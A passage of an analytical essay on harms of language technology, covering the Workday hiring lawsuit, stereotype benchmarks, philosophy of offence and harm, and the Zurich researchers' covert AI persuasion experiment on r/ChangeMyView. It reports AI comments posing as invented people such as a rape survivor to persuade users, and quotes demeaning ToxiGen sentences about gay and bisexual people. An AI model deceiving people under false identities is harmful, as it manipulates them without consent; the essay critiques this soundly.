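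To belong to the collective, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also says that employers choose which features to switch on, that their recruiters decide whom to reject, and that no claimant has shown an injury traceable to Workday. According to Workday, the claimants' own expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, the claimants lack important evidence, because they need selection rates by age to show disparate impact by age.

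Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. In their statements, the claimants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so finding both outcomes in both groups tells us very little. Comparing rates would tell us more. If older applicants' chances fell relative to younger ones' when an employer switched a feature on, but not over the same period at employers that left it off, that would be good evidence that the feature caused the drop.

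In March the claimants mainly have to persuade Lin that their claims have enough in common for one court to try them together. That is hard when the disputed features came from two companies and each employer set them up differently. To win, they would have to identify a specific practice, show that it caused a disparity, and show that Workday is legally responsible for what employers did with its product. Anyone seeking lost wages would probably also face an argument about whether they would have got the job. A matched-guise test could at most help show that such a disparity is plausible. It wouldn't show that Workday's features behave like GPT-4, or that any applicant's dialect reached those features.

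### Caution before proof

The linguist Philip Resnik thinks evidence of this kind should still change what companies do. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2025), he argues that a model trained to predict human text can't distinguish acceptable generalizations from unacceptable ones. Working in healthcare is part of what "nurse" means, and most nurses are women only by an accident of history, but both show up as patterns in text. He concludes that companies can't get rid of harmful bias without changing how they build the models.

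A reader of Resnik's draft asked whether the harm was real. Resnik searched the literature and consulted experts, but found it "surprisingly difficult" to locate any systematic study of real-world harm from language models. As far as he could tell, all the studies of bias were *in vitro*, like tests on cells in a dish. He accepts that the question was fair. But if a promising drug shows signs of harm in laboratory studies, its maker may delay, reformulate or abandon it without waiting for patients to fall ill, and even a toaster sold in an American supermarket carries a safety label.

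One objection is that a hypothetical decision in a test is weak evidence about a real one. Real trials have witnesses and lawyers, and real hiring involves qualifications and interviews, any of which could outweigh the effect of a few words in dialect. Test results also go out of date quickly. GPT-3.5 favored white names, but an employer who adjusted every later model in the opposite direction would have widened the gap in most of the models that Gao and colleagues tested.

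Both arguments are sound, because they concern different questions. A warning sign in the laboratory leads a drug company to run more tests, but it doesn't prove that the drug has injured a patient. Similarly, Hofmann and colleagues' results justify testing a hiring tool for dialect bias before selling it and monitoring it afterwards, but they don't establish that anyone has lost a job. Testing and monitoring are a small burden compared with the harm a prejudiced tool could do to the people it screens.

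Researchers often compare a new drug with the existing treatment. Resnik doesn't apply this part of the drug comparison to hiring, where the existing treatment is a recruiter who may also be prejudiced. If a tool is less biased than the recruiters, delaying it would also deprive some applicants of interviews. Resnik answers the general point that people are biased by saying that we have long experience of countering human prejudice and that designers can change a model. This is a good reason to expect more of software in the long run, but an employer can't use it to choose between software and recruiters this year.

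### Injustice instead of harm

Schulz, Lanzing and Martinez Brenner think researchers who look for harm are looking for the wrong thing. In *Moving beyond harm* (2025), they examined how NLP papers from 2022 discuss discrimination. They found 207 relevant papers by searching for keywords and reading abstracts, then took a random sample of 50. "Harm" and "bias" dominated the vocabulary, but only 22 of the 50 papers contained any attempt to explain their moral claims. The main contribution of all but one paper was a technical fix or a measurement of bias.

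The sample is small, so the true share of papers that attempt an explanation could be from about a third to a little over half. Schulz and colleagues also left out the conferences on AI and society, where such explanations are probably more common. Still, the result fits what Blodgett and colleagues found in earlier papers. A paper that reports a difference in word probabilities needs such an explanation more than a medical paper on cancer does, because it is much less obvious what is wrong with the difference.

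Schulz and colleagues then argue that harm is neither sufficient nor necessary for discrimination. Their examples clearly show that it isn't sufficient. A person whom a court rightly punishes is harmed but not discriminated against, and the same is true of someone hit by a falling coconut.

Schulz and colleagues' example of why harm isn't necessary is less convincing. Workers in Kenya earned about two dollars an hour to clean toxic material from ChatGPT's output. Schulz and colleagues say economic harm is hard to show because the pay was good by local standards, and that the arrangement would be unjust even if the work did no psychological damage. But someone who takes fair pay as the baseline will say the workers did suffer economic harm. The case also looks more like exploitation than discrimination. Diberardino and colleagues give a better example, a job applicant whom Company A's algorithm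 wronged without harming.

They propose injustice as the central notion instead, above all structural injustice. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young explained this idea through Sandy, an imaginary single mother who has to leave her flat when a developer converts the building. The flats she can afford are far from her work, so she buys a car, and then she can't pay a new landlord's deposit. She faces homelessness even though the developer, the landlords and her employer have all followed the accepted rules. For Young, the wrong is that their ordinary conduct combines to put people in Sandy's position at risk of losing their homes.

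An AAE speaker looking for work may be in a similar position. Teachers mark the dialect as incorrect, employers ask for "professional" English, and developers train models on text in which people mock how AAE speakers talk. A recruiter then relies on a model's score. Perhaps none of these people intends to exclude anyone, and removing the prejudice from the model would leave the other practices unchanged.

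Schulz and colleagues take their definition from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who holds that a structure is unjust when the practices that make it up distort our understanding of what is valuable, or "organize us in ways that are unjust/harmful/wrong". The second half of this definition is circular, because it uses the word "unjust" to define injustice, and it still relies on harm. Schulz and colleagues therefore explain injustice through democratic equality, meaning equal rights and equal opportunities to take part in society. They also say that harm should remain one of the central reasons why discrimination is wrong, so they aren't proposing to replace it.

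Schulz and colleagues' strongest example is facial recognition. Companies responded to its high error rates on women and people of colour by collecting more varied data, but a more accurate system could make it easier for a state to oppress a minority. A researcher who measured only errors would call the more accurate system an improvement. But Schulz and colleagues themselves say it might increase harm, so their example is a stronger argument against relying on bias as a measure than against caring about harm.

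The main objection to their proposal is that injustice is harder to measure than harm. Measuring harm already requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, but two people who agree on that estimate, and on which interests count, can usually agree on how much harm there was. They could agree on all the facts about a labour market and still disagree about whether it is just, because one follows Rawls and the other Nozick. Schulz and colleagues hope that the complexity of injustice will push researchers to investigate more deeply. Their own sample gives this only mixed support. Papers about fairness were better explained than papers about harm or bias, but nearly all of them concentrated on mathematical definitions of fairness and ignored the social processes behind the numbers.

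Some evidence of injustice is easier to collect than evidence of individual harm. The four-fifths rule compares the share of each group that is selected, which is what a justice-based critic wants to know first, and applying it doesn't require knowing who would have got which job. Researchers can also compare the wages of people who speak different dialects, and check whether jobs that demand "professional" English really need it. These studies should include employers that use no screening software. If speakers of African American English do just as badly there, a fairer model will not get many of them hired.

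## Stereotyped text: is a demeaning output itself a harm?

Some complaints about language technology involve no lost job, loan or service. Researchers created ToxiGen, a large collection of sentences about minority groups written by a language model, to train software that detects hateful text. It includes "Gay men are not very masculine", "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" and "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing". *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) uses these sentences to illustrate stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, the usual kinds of representational harm. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) gives a milder example, a real conversation about football in which ChatGPT's answers were informative but biased. The worry is that some players' skills go unrecognised.

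One view is that a demeaning sentence, such as one saying that bisexual people aren't real, does harm as soon as a system produces it, because it depicts people as inferior or denies that they exist. The opposing view is that it does no harm until it changes what somebody believes, how somebody feels or how somebody treats other people. The first view is built into the usual definition of representational harm without an argument, because the definition covers only how a system depicts groups and not what follows. If harm is a setback to interests, defenders of the first view have to say which interest of bisexual people suffered when a computer in a laboratory produced that sentence. Researchers can find the harm by reading outputs if the first view is right, but they have to study readers if the second is.

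### What a stereotype score measures

Even measuring stereotyping in outputs is hard. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow from the social sciences the idea of a construct, something researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. Socioeconomic status is a construct, and a researcher who uses income as a stand-in for it will rank a wealthy artist with low earnings too low. Stereotyping is also a construct, and a benchmark score is a stand-in for it.

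A reliable measure gives similar results when nothing has changed. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a program meant to measure how well teachers teach, and hardly anyone's teaching changes that much in a year. But a measure can also be reliable and wrong, because averaging many readings removes random errors but not errors that mostly go in the same direction. Men exaggerate their height on dating sites more often and by more than women do, so averaging a million profiles would still overstate the height difference between the sexes.

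Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity, the match between a measure and what it is meant to capture, into seven aspects. They treat it as a matter of degree that researchers have to argue for, not a box to tick. Applied to a benchmark for stereotypes, the seven aspects lead to questions like these:

| Aspect | Question about a stereotype benchmark |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? |
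| Content validity | Do the test items cover stereotyping, and only stereotyping? |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with those from measures already shown to be sound? |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores also track something irrelevant, such as clumsy wording? |
| Predictive validity | Do models with worse scores write more stereotypes for real users? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does a model trained on hateful forums score worse, as anyone would expect? |
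| Consequential validity | What happens once companies start relying on the scores? |

When a construct has several conflicting definitions, Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to state which one they are using. They think many disputes that look mathematical are about values. A high count of stereotyped sentences on a benchmark therefore can't settle whether a stereotyped sentence is a harm.

### The audit of 2021

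Su Lin Blodgett, who led the 2020 survey of "bias" research, and four colleagues applied this approach to four benchmarks in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021). StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test which of several sentences a language model finds more probable. WinoBias and Winogender test whether a program attaches a pronoun to the right person or assumes, for example, that "she" must be the nurse. Blodgett's team examined the test items and what the benchmarks' makers had written about them, and listed the pitfalls they found. Some items contained errors of grammar or logic, some changed two things at once, and some compared groups that weren't comparable. Depending on the benchmark, between 0 and 58 per cent of the tests had no pitfalls.

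One type of bias test gives a model an opening sentence that mentions a group, then a choice between a continuation that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. Choosing the stereotype counts as evidence of bias. In one item, the opening sentence was about Norwegian salmon, so the model's choice is no evidence of how it depicts Norwegians. *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) cites this item as an example of researchers treating any link between a group and something else as harmful.

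Faulty tests can push a benchmark score up or down. Suppose a model chooses the stereotyped sentence in 600 of 1,000 tests, a score of 60 per cent, but only 580 of the tests are sound. If the model chose at random in the 420 faulty tests, it picked the stereotype in 210 of them and in 390 of the sound ones, so its score on the sound tests is 67 per cent. If quirks of wording led it to choose the "stereotyped" sentence in 70 per cent of the faulty tests, its score on the sound ones is 53 per cent, barely above chance. Not every flaw ruins a test, so the real distortion may be smaller.

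The audit is now dated. Its four benchmarks date from 2018 to 2020, and CrowS-Pairs now carries a warning from its creators that it may not be a good indicator of social bias in language models.

### Measurement in 2025 and 2026

Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose work involved checking systems built on language models for such harms. Half worked at large technology companies. No more than two of them used any one public test or dataset, and five had found none useful enough to use. One had looked through a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. Half were uneasy about public benchmarks because the answers may be in a model's training data. Another complaint was that "you end up with a number"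 but can't tell when it is bad enough to matter.

*Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), a shorter account of the interviews, reports that 11 of the 12 participants raised problems of validity. Nine felt that measuring representational harms took more information, or different information, than measuring harms such as breaches of privacy. These counts are probably inflated, because the interviewers asked about any problem on their list that a participant hadn't mentioned. The sample is also small, and many people the researchers approached declined to take part, often because of confidentiality agreements. All the interviews took place in the summer of 2024.

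If a company's own records contain no data on a stereotype, that may be because the company never looked for it. Some participants gave low priority to measuring a harm if they couldn't already see how to fix it. Others reported that colleagues thought well-trained models so unlikely to produce openly demeaning text that checking for it was a waste of time.

Newer studies let models write freely instead of choosing between prepared sentences. In *StereoTales* (2026), researchers looked for traits that appeared together unusually often in AI-written stories, then asked members of the public which links were harmful. For example, characters over 65 were more often retired, which is harmless, and characters with only basic education were more often conservative, which may be harmful. Asking the public is better than trusting the researchers' intuitions, but the instructions may have steered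 the answers because they gave both examples and commented on how harmful each was.

Some stereotyping is visible only when texts are compared. In *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), researchers had three models write messages about climate change for different audiences. The messages for men and younger people tended to be more assertive, while those for women and older people tended to be warmer and softer. A woman who receives a warm message doesn't know that a man received a firmer one, so neither reading her message nor asking her how she feels about it would reveal the pattern.

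### Felt harm and changed behaviour

Wang and colleagues tested whether stereotyped errors upset people and whether they change how people think and act. Their experiments used photo search, not text, but few other studies have tested both sides of the dispute so directly.

In an initial online survey, 80 people said which of 80 objects Americans associate with men or with women. Only 13 objects were considered stereotyped by more than half of the respondents, including handbags for women and trucks for men. Nobody linked keyboards with either sex, although earlier researchers had treated a program's tendency to wrongly detect keyboards in photos of men as a stereotype. People who agreed on a stereotype often disagreed about the reason for it. Some explained the link between women and cats by the phrase "cat lady", others by women being called kittens, and others by women being called cougars.

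The researchers then randomly divided 600 people into three groups and showed them pages of search results. In one version, the first group saw results for "oven" that included three mistaken photos, all of women. The second group saw the same search with mistaken photos of men. The third group saw the same photos as the first, but the search term was "bowl". This was possible because every photo with an oven also contained a bowl. Afterwards, participants labelled pictures, estimated how often men and women use ovens, rated women's warmth and competence, and answered questions about their attitudes to women. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups.

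A separate group of 100 people rated how personally harmful they found different errors, from 0 to 9. Women rated errors that fitted a stereotype 1.06 points more harmful than neutral errors. Men rated them 0.18 points more harmful, which could be due to chance. A further 300 people rated how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed the errors made them, and the gap between stereotyped and neutral errors was 0.67 points for women and 0.33 for men. Wang and colleagues call these feelings "experiential harm", and they did not find the changes in belief, attitude or behaviour that they call "pragmatic harm".

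The experiment can't show that stereotyped errors leave behaviour unchanged. Participants saw one page with three mistakes, while people meet stereotypes all their lives, and Wang and colleagues think the effects may be too slow and diffuse for a survey to detect. With 200 people in each group, an experiment would also miss a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations more than 80% of the time. The ratings, on the other hand, can overstate harm, because asking people how harmful they find something invites them to find it at least a little harmful. A difference of one point on a ten-point scale is also modest.

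Men were more upset when the program wrongly detected skirts or lipstick in photos of men than in photos of women. Wang and colleagues suggest that this reflects anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and that designers should give it less weight. They may well be right, but then feelings can't serve as independent evidence of which errors to fix, because someone first has to judge which feelings deserve weight. A sceptic will ask why the women's ratings should count. The best answer is that errors about women and ovens fit a long history of women having fewer choices, but that is an argument about justice and doesn't come from the ratings.

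### Can AI-written text change readers' minds?

Experiments with text have found larger effects, at least in the short run. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), 782 people across four experiments formed first impressions of others with the help of character descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Descriptions that gave men and women stereotypical traits made people's impressions more stereotyped than they had been. Descriptions that went against the stereotypes effectively reversed the original bias.

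This result is good evidence that AI-written text can influence how people judge a person. It is weaker evidence about stereotypes, because someone who reads that a particular woman is gentle and then judges her to be gentle is using what they were told about her, and need not have changed their mind about women in general. The result also gives a consequentialist a reason to want text that challenges stereotypes, not just text that avoids them.

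*Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes* comes closer to the general question because it studies chatbots that assert stereotypes outright. The title overstates the findings. Neither liberal women nor conservative men showed the effect for the stereotype about gender and mathematics. Liberal women did show an indirect influence for a different stereotype that they were more willing to believe. An effect limited to certain groups and stereotypes is easier to find by chance than a general one, so other researchers should repeat the experiments before anyone relies on the results.

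In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026), participants who didn't know where the statements came from agreed less with biased statements from Google's autocomplete than with unbiased statements about gender. They may have rejected the bias, or they may have disliked the machine's style. The comparison can't separate these explanations or show whether reading the biased statements had a lasting effect.

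A study that finds no effect on readers is informative only if the text they read was biased. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of students who write with AI, therefore tested its materials first. The researchers set up one model to be biased, left another neutral, and had both write essays about the careers of men and women. On a scale of how far an essay presented its subject as active and in charge, women scored 0.288 with the biased model and 0.591 with the neutral one, while men's scores hardly differed. The biased model recommended stereotypical jobs 74 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for the neutral one. The researchers call such jobs "over five times more likely" with the biased model, but that is the ratio of the odds, and the rate only about doubled.

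None of these experiments covers the months or years over which people use a chatbot. A company could run a better one by giving a random half of its consenting users a version trained to avoid stereotypes, then comparing the two groups' beliefs and choices after a year. With hundreds of thousands of users, even a very small effect would show up.

### Changes in the mind

Chien and Danks think the field has paid too much attention to outward behaviour. They surveyed definitions of representational harm and found that nearly all identify it by observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination. They object that these definitions rest on the assumption that exposure to a stereotype makes people accept it, although people also reason and draw on their own experience. The definitions also leave it unclear whether a biased output causes an inequality or only reflects one.

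One of their examples is a loan applicant whom an algorithm labels a credit risk but still approves. The applicant loses no money, but may be harmed by coming to think less of themselves. In another, an algorithm associates low education with poor credit. This association is unflattering but may do no harm, since it may be accurate and useful to a government that wants to widen access to loans. Deleting it could harm applicants if lenders then approved them without the support they need.

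Chien and Danks propose counting changes in people's thoughts and emotions as representational harms if they "potentially result in harm". This is too broad because it treats risks of harm as harms. It also uses the word "harm" to define a kind of harm. It seems right to count such a change as a harm only when it is itself a setback, such as a lasting loss of confidence, and otherwise as a possible cause of harm.

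Chien and Danks point out that psychologists already have questionnaires for many of these mental changes, such as the Social Phobia Inventory for people who come to fear confirming a stereotype. But a company can't survey users after every conversation, so they expect researchers often to rely on behaviour as indirect evidence. They add that effects too small to matter for one person can matter for a group. If a chatbot made each of 100,000 women a tenth of a percentage point less likely to apply for a certain job, 100 fewer would apply, and no questionnaire could identify those 100 women.

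### What a sentence does and what it brings about

The philosopher J. L. Austin separated what people do in saying something from what they bring about by saying it. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" has made a request, even if nobody responds. Philosophers call making the request an illocutionary act. Any result, such as getting the listener to pass the salt or annoying them, is a perlocutionary effect.

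Corvi and colleagues apply this distinction to representational harm, treating stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as acts and harms as effects of those acts. A stereotyping sentence, such as "Gay men are not very masculine," presents a group's members as alike and different from others, and treats some trait as a mark of really belonging. A demeaning sentence sets a group apart in a way that disempowers it, without treating a trait as a mark of belonging. An erasing sentence denies differences that matter to people, for instance by denying that a group exists. The full taxonomy divides these acts into more than 30 patterns, including some that sound like compliments, such as praising a whole group for its bravery.

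The taxonomy shows which claims a researcher can check by reading. For example, an annotator can judge whether a sentence compares a group to children. An earlier list of representational harms included people's diminished ability to take part in public debate. Corvi and colleagues reply that this is an effect, which nobody can measure from outputs alone. They recommend studying people's behaviour over time under different experimental conditions.

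Corvi and colleagues are less convincing about the harm itself. They hold that a stereotyping sentence entrenches a harmful social hierarchy at the moment a system generates it. But they also hold that a language model has no intentions, so the meaning of its output depends on how a human reader takes it. If nobody reads the output, it is hard to see how it could have entrenched anything. If entrenchment is an effect in the world, it needs evidence like any other effect, and Wang and colleagues looked for something similar and didn't find it. Corvi and colleagues could reply that every stereotyped sentence adds to the text from which people and future models learn, but that too depends on the sentence reaching someone.

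### Offence, harm and standing

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and that disliking what someone does or says is not enough. He also thought the same opinion could be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

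Feinberg developed the distinction in *Offense to Others* (1985). Offence is an unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust, shame or annoyance, and it usually passes without setting back any interest. He thought the law could sometimes restrict it, depending on how serious it was and how easily people could avoid it. He imagined a bus passenger who has to sit through one revolting scene after another or get off and be late. Most of the feelings that Wang and colleagues recorded look like offence in this sense, and calling them "experiential harm" makes them sound more serious than the ratings suggest. But distress that keeps someone from sleeping or working does set back their interests. Like the bus passenger, a pupil whose school requires the use of a chatbot can't avoid offence as easily as an adult who can close the app.

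Other philosophers think this discussion of feelings misses what is wrong with demeaning speech. Rae Langton, in *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993), uses the example of a legislator in apartheid South Africa who says, in the course of making law, that Black people are not permitted to vote. In saying this, the legislator ranks Black people as inferior and takes away a right, in addition to causing any later subordination. A visitor who said the same sentence would only be describing the law, because a visitor lacks the legislator's authority. Langton argues that pornography may subordinate women in a similar way if it has authority for its audience.

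Jeremy Waldron's *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) opens with a Muslim father who comes across a hostile public sign while walking with his children. Waldron is concerned less with the father's feelings than with his assurance that others will treat him as an ordinary member of society. Deborah Hellman, in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. To demean people is to treat them as having less worth, from a position that gives the treatment force. Whether an act demeans depends on its social context, and it can do so without bad intentions or hurt feelings.

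These arguments apply to machines to different degrees. Langton's requires the speaker to have authority, and a language model has none of its own. Corvi and colleagues cite Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who argue that such systems shouldn't make declarations, the kind of speech that changes someone's legal status, because they lack the authority. An institution can lend a system its authority, however. The sentence "bisexuality isn't real" doesn't rank anyone when it appears in a research dataset. But if a benefits office presents its chatbot's answers as official, and the chatbot says this to an applicant, the applicant has good reason to think that the office doesn't recognise people like them.

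Waldron's argument assumes a public audience. A sign in the street shows its targets that they have enemies nearby and shows those enemies that they are not alone, whereas a chatbot's reply usually reaches one person. Search suggestions shown to millions of people are more like the sign. His argument also depends partly on effects, so applying it requires finding out whether people have lost confidence in how others will treat them.

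Hellman's argument carries over best because it doesn't require intent. The agent is the company, which chose to release the system and has the status to make its treatment of people count. It would be unfair to read contempt into every sentence that a determined user can extract, and researchers had to work to produce ToxiGen. But a company treats a group's standing as unimportant if it learns that its product regularly describes that group as defective in ordinary use and doesn't fix it. In the terms used here, that is a wrong, and it may also be a harm. A rights-based critic can make the accusation without surveying readers, but would need to know how often the system writes such things unprompted, who receives them, and what the company did once it found out.

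## The Reddit persuasion experiment: can people be wronged without measurable loss?

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in these debates to test how persuasive they were. Nobody has shown that any user lost money, work or health as a result. The forum's moderators still hold that the experiment was wrong, and that a better-designed one would have been wrong too.

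### What the researchers did

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, describes how they randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply. Each time, the software drafted 16 replies and a model picked the best. The researchers say one of them checked every comment for harmful content.

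The moderators (CMV Mod Team, *META*, 2025) found that some of the accounts posed as invented people, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments, although The Decoder, a technology news site, put the total at 1,783. In 42.9 per cent of the archive, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own, and in 46.1 per cent it referred to somebody else's. Even a passing mention of "teenagers" counted towards the second figure, so it doesn't show how many comments exploited personal profiles. A language model labelled the comments, so both percentages are approximate.

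The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. But according to the university's account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee called the project "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, though this advice wasn't binding. According to the moderators, the researchers later switched from values-based arguments to personalized ones without going back to the committee. The university told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left before the study began, so responsibility lay with the researchers.

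The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and, on 26 April, told the forum. They asked for an apology and for the results to stay unpublished. The university replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but that the risks were minimal and the insights too important to suppress. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers first defended their work, then apologized and decided not to publish.

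No outcome of Reddit's legal demands or the university's inquiry appears to be public. The university's ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. In May 2025, Reddit announced new checks that users are human, as Gülen reported in *Reddit says AI bots are too good now some users must verify* (2025). But as of November 2026, it still asked for proof only when it suspected a bot, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026).

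### What each side offered as evidence

The researchers defended the experiment in terms of its consequences. They argued that people on this forum ask to hear opposing arguments, that someone had screened every comment, and that society needed to know how well AI could manipulate people. In its reply, the university also weighed small risks against useful findings.

The moderators' main complaint was that nobody had asked for consent. They called the forum "a decidedly human space" and said that its users had not come to debate with AI or to take part in experiments. If they are right, the deception itself was the injury, and a survey showing that every user was well afterwards wouldn't refute their complaint. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), said both that deceiving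 people without consent isn't low risk and that the users' reactions showed harm. Her second claim, unlike the moderators' complaint, needs evidence about how users fared, and an angry comment thread is rather weak evidence of that.

The findings were also less useful than the defence suggests. Personalized comments earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent and those from the specially trained model 9 per cent, against 3 per cent for human comments. Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no detectable difference. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those later deleted, which left 478. If annoyed posters were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. Comments in which the AI posed as a rape survivor may also have persuaded people out of sympathy, which would reveal little about how well AI argues.

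### When researchers may deceive people

Informed consent means that a person understands what someone proposes to do to them and agrees to it on that basis. *The Belmont Report* (1979), by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, is the classic statement of why researchers need it. The American government set up the commission after learning that its own health service had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study them. The report has three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, and it is the main source of the duty to get consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm and maximizing the benefits of research relative to its risks. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

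These principles leave room for some deception, since a study of how people react to false news may be worthless if they know the news is false. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions under which the 2009 version of the American rules let a review board waive consent. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, it must be impracticable without the waiver, and participants should get the relevant information afterwards where appropriate. The waiver must also not adversely affect their rights and welfare. That last condition can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the researchers violated anyone's rights. American rules didn't bind the Swiss team, but the other three conditions are a fair test of the study.

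Minimal risk means, roughly, no more risk than people meet in daily life. Most of the comments probably met this standard, since Reddit users argue with rude and dishonest strangers every day. The comments from a fake trauma counsellor are harder to judge, because they might have been replies to someone in real distress. The researchers could check what their accounts wrote but not who was reading, and they published no follow-up of the people they had replied to. Even if they had questioned all 1,061 posters and found nobody seriously hurt, the true risk of serious harm could still have been about 1 in 350. Calling the risk minimal was a reasonable guess about the typical user, but nobody had measured it.

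The researchers said that revealing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. Labelling each comment would have done so, but people can agree in advance to a study that hides something from them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants consented to take part without being told whether they would talk to a person or a machine. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers warned participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, and set up alerts for dangerous exchanges. These designs lose some realism because, as the Zurich draft points out, people who have signed up for a study may behave differently from people who haven't.

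Other designs would have given people more say in whether they took part. In *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), researchers replied to climate-change deniers from accounts whose profiles said they were research bots, although they admit that some people may not have looked. A reader of Retraction Watch suggested asking the forum's members whether they would accept deceptive posts in general for the sake of research, without saying when the posts would appear. The Reddit researchers could also have measured persuasion without inventing a rape survivor. The moderators say they would have refused permission. But impracticability is a reason to waive consent only when knowing about the study would spoil the results, not when people would say no. Otherwise researchers could skip asking whenever they expected a refusal.

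The debriefing was late and incomplete. Someone who changed their mind in November because of a "survivor's" story waited more than five months for the public announcement, partly because the moderators delayed it while the university handled their complaint. Anyone who had left the forum might never have heard about the experiment. The moderators listed 13 accounts whose comments users could still read in context, but Reddit had already removed others. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), by contrast, participants who had been exposed to potentially false claims got a corrective debriefing before they left the study. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants learned at the end whether a human or an AI had been persuading them.

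The experiment may have passed the minimal-risk test, but it failed the necessity test, at least for the false identities, and did poorly on debriefing. The committee had already pointed to most of this in its advice.

### The nap in your bed

The rules on deception still give a lot of weight to risk. In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives an example without any. While you are out, a stranger enters your home without damaging the lock, takes a nap in your bed, and leaves everything clean. You never find out. You are no worse off, but most people think the stranger has wronged you.

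Ripstein argues against Mill's principle that only harm to others justifies limiting freedom. He thinks what matters is each person's independence, meaning that you decide what your body and belongings are used for. In his view, the stranger wronged you by using your bed for a purpose you hadn't agreed to, whatever the effects.

One reply is that you did suffer harm, because you have an interest in controlling who enters your home. This saves Mill's principle but makes it nearly empty, since any breach of a right could count as a setback to the interest in not having it breached. A better reply is that a rule against trespass prevents harm overall, because most intruders aren't so careful. That is a good reason for having the law, but it seems to misdescribe your complaint, which is about what this intruder did in your bedroom, not what burglars do in general.

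A forum user might have received an AI comment, found it helpful, awarded a delta and never heard about the experiment. If Ripstein is right, this user has a complaint too, because the researchers used the user's time and openness for a study they hadn't agreed to join. The researchers' apology expressed regret for "the discomfort that the study may have caused," which leaves out this complaint, because a user who never learned of the study felt no discomfort from it.

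The comparison is imperfect because posters on r/ChangeMyView invite strangers to change their minds, while people don't invite strangers to nap in their beds. Whether the experiment resembles a trespass depends on the terms of the posters' invitation.

### Two Kantian tests

In *Case Study*, Prabhumoye, Boldt and colleagues (2020) offer two tests for language technology from the tradition of Immanuel Kant, who judged acts by rules and duties instead of results. Under the first, the generalization principle, an action is unethical if everyone doing it for the same reasons would contradict those reasons. For example, someone who makes a contract they don't mean to keep relies on the other person's trust. If everyone did the same, nobody would trust contracts, and making a false one would achieve nothing.

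The Zurich researchers posted AI comments under invented identities to see how people respond when they think a human is talking to them. If everyone with a question about persuasion did this, readers would stop assuming that commenters were human, and the method would no longer work. Described this way, the experiment fails the test. It might pass if we describe the action as running one covert study on an urgent question, with ethical review and disclosure afterwards, because few people are ever in that position and a forum might survive all of their studies. Prabhumoye and colleagues concede that there is considerable leeway in how to apply the test. But the narrow description is too generous to the researchers, who didn't follow the review's advice, and plenty of other teams would consider their own questions urgent.

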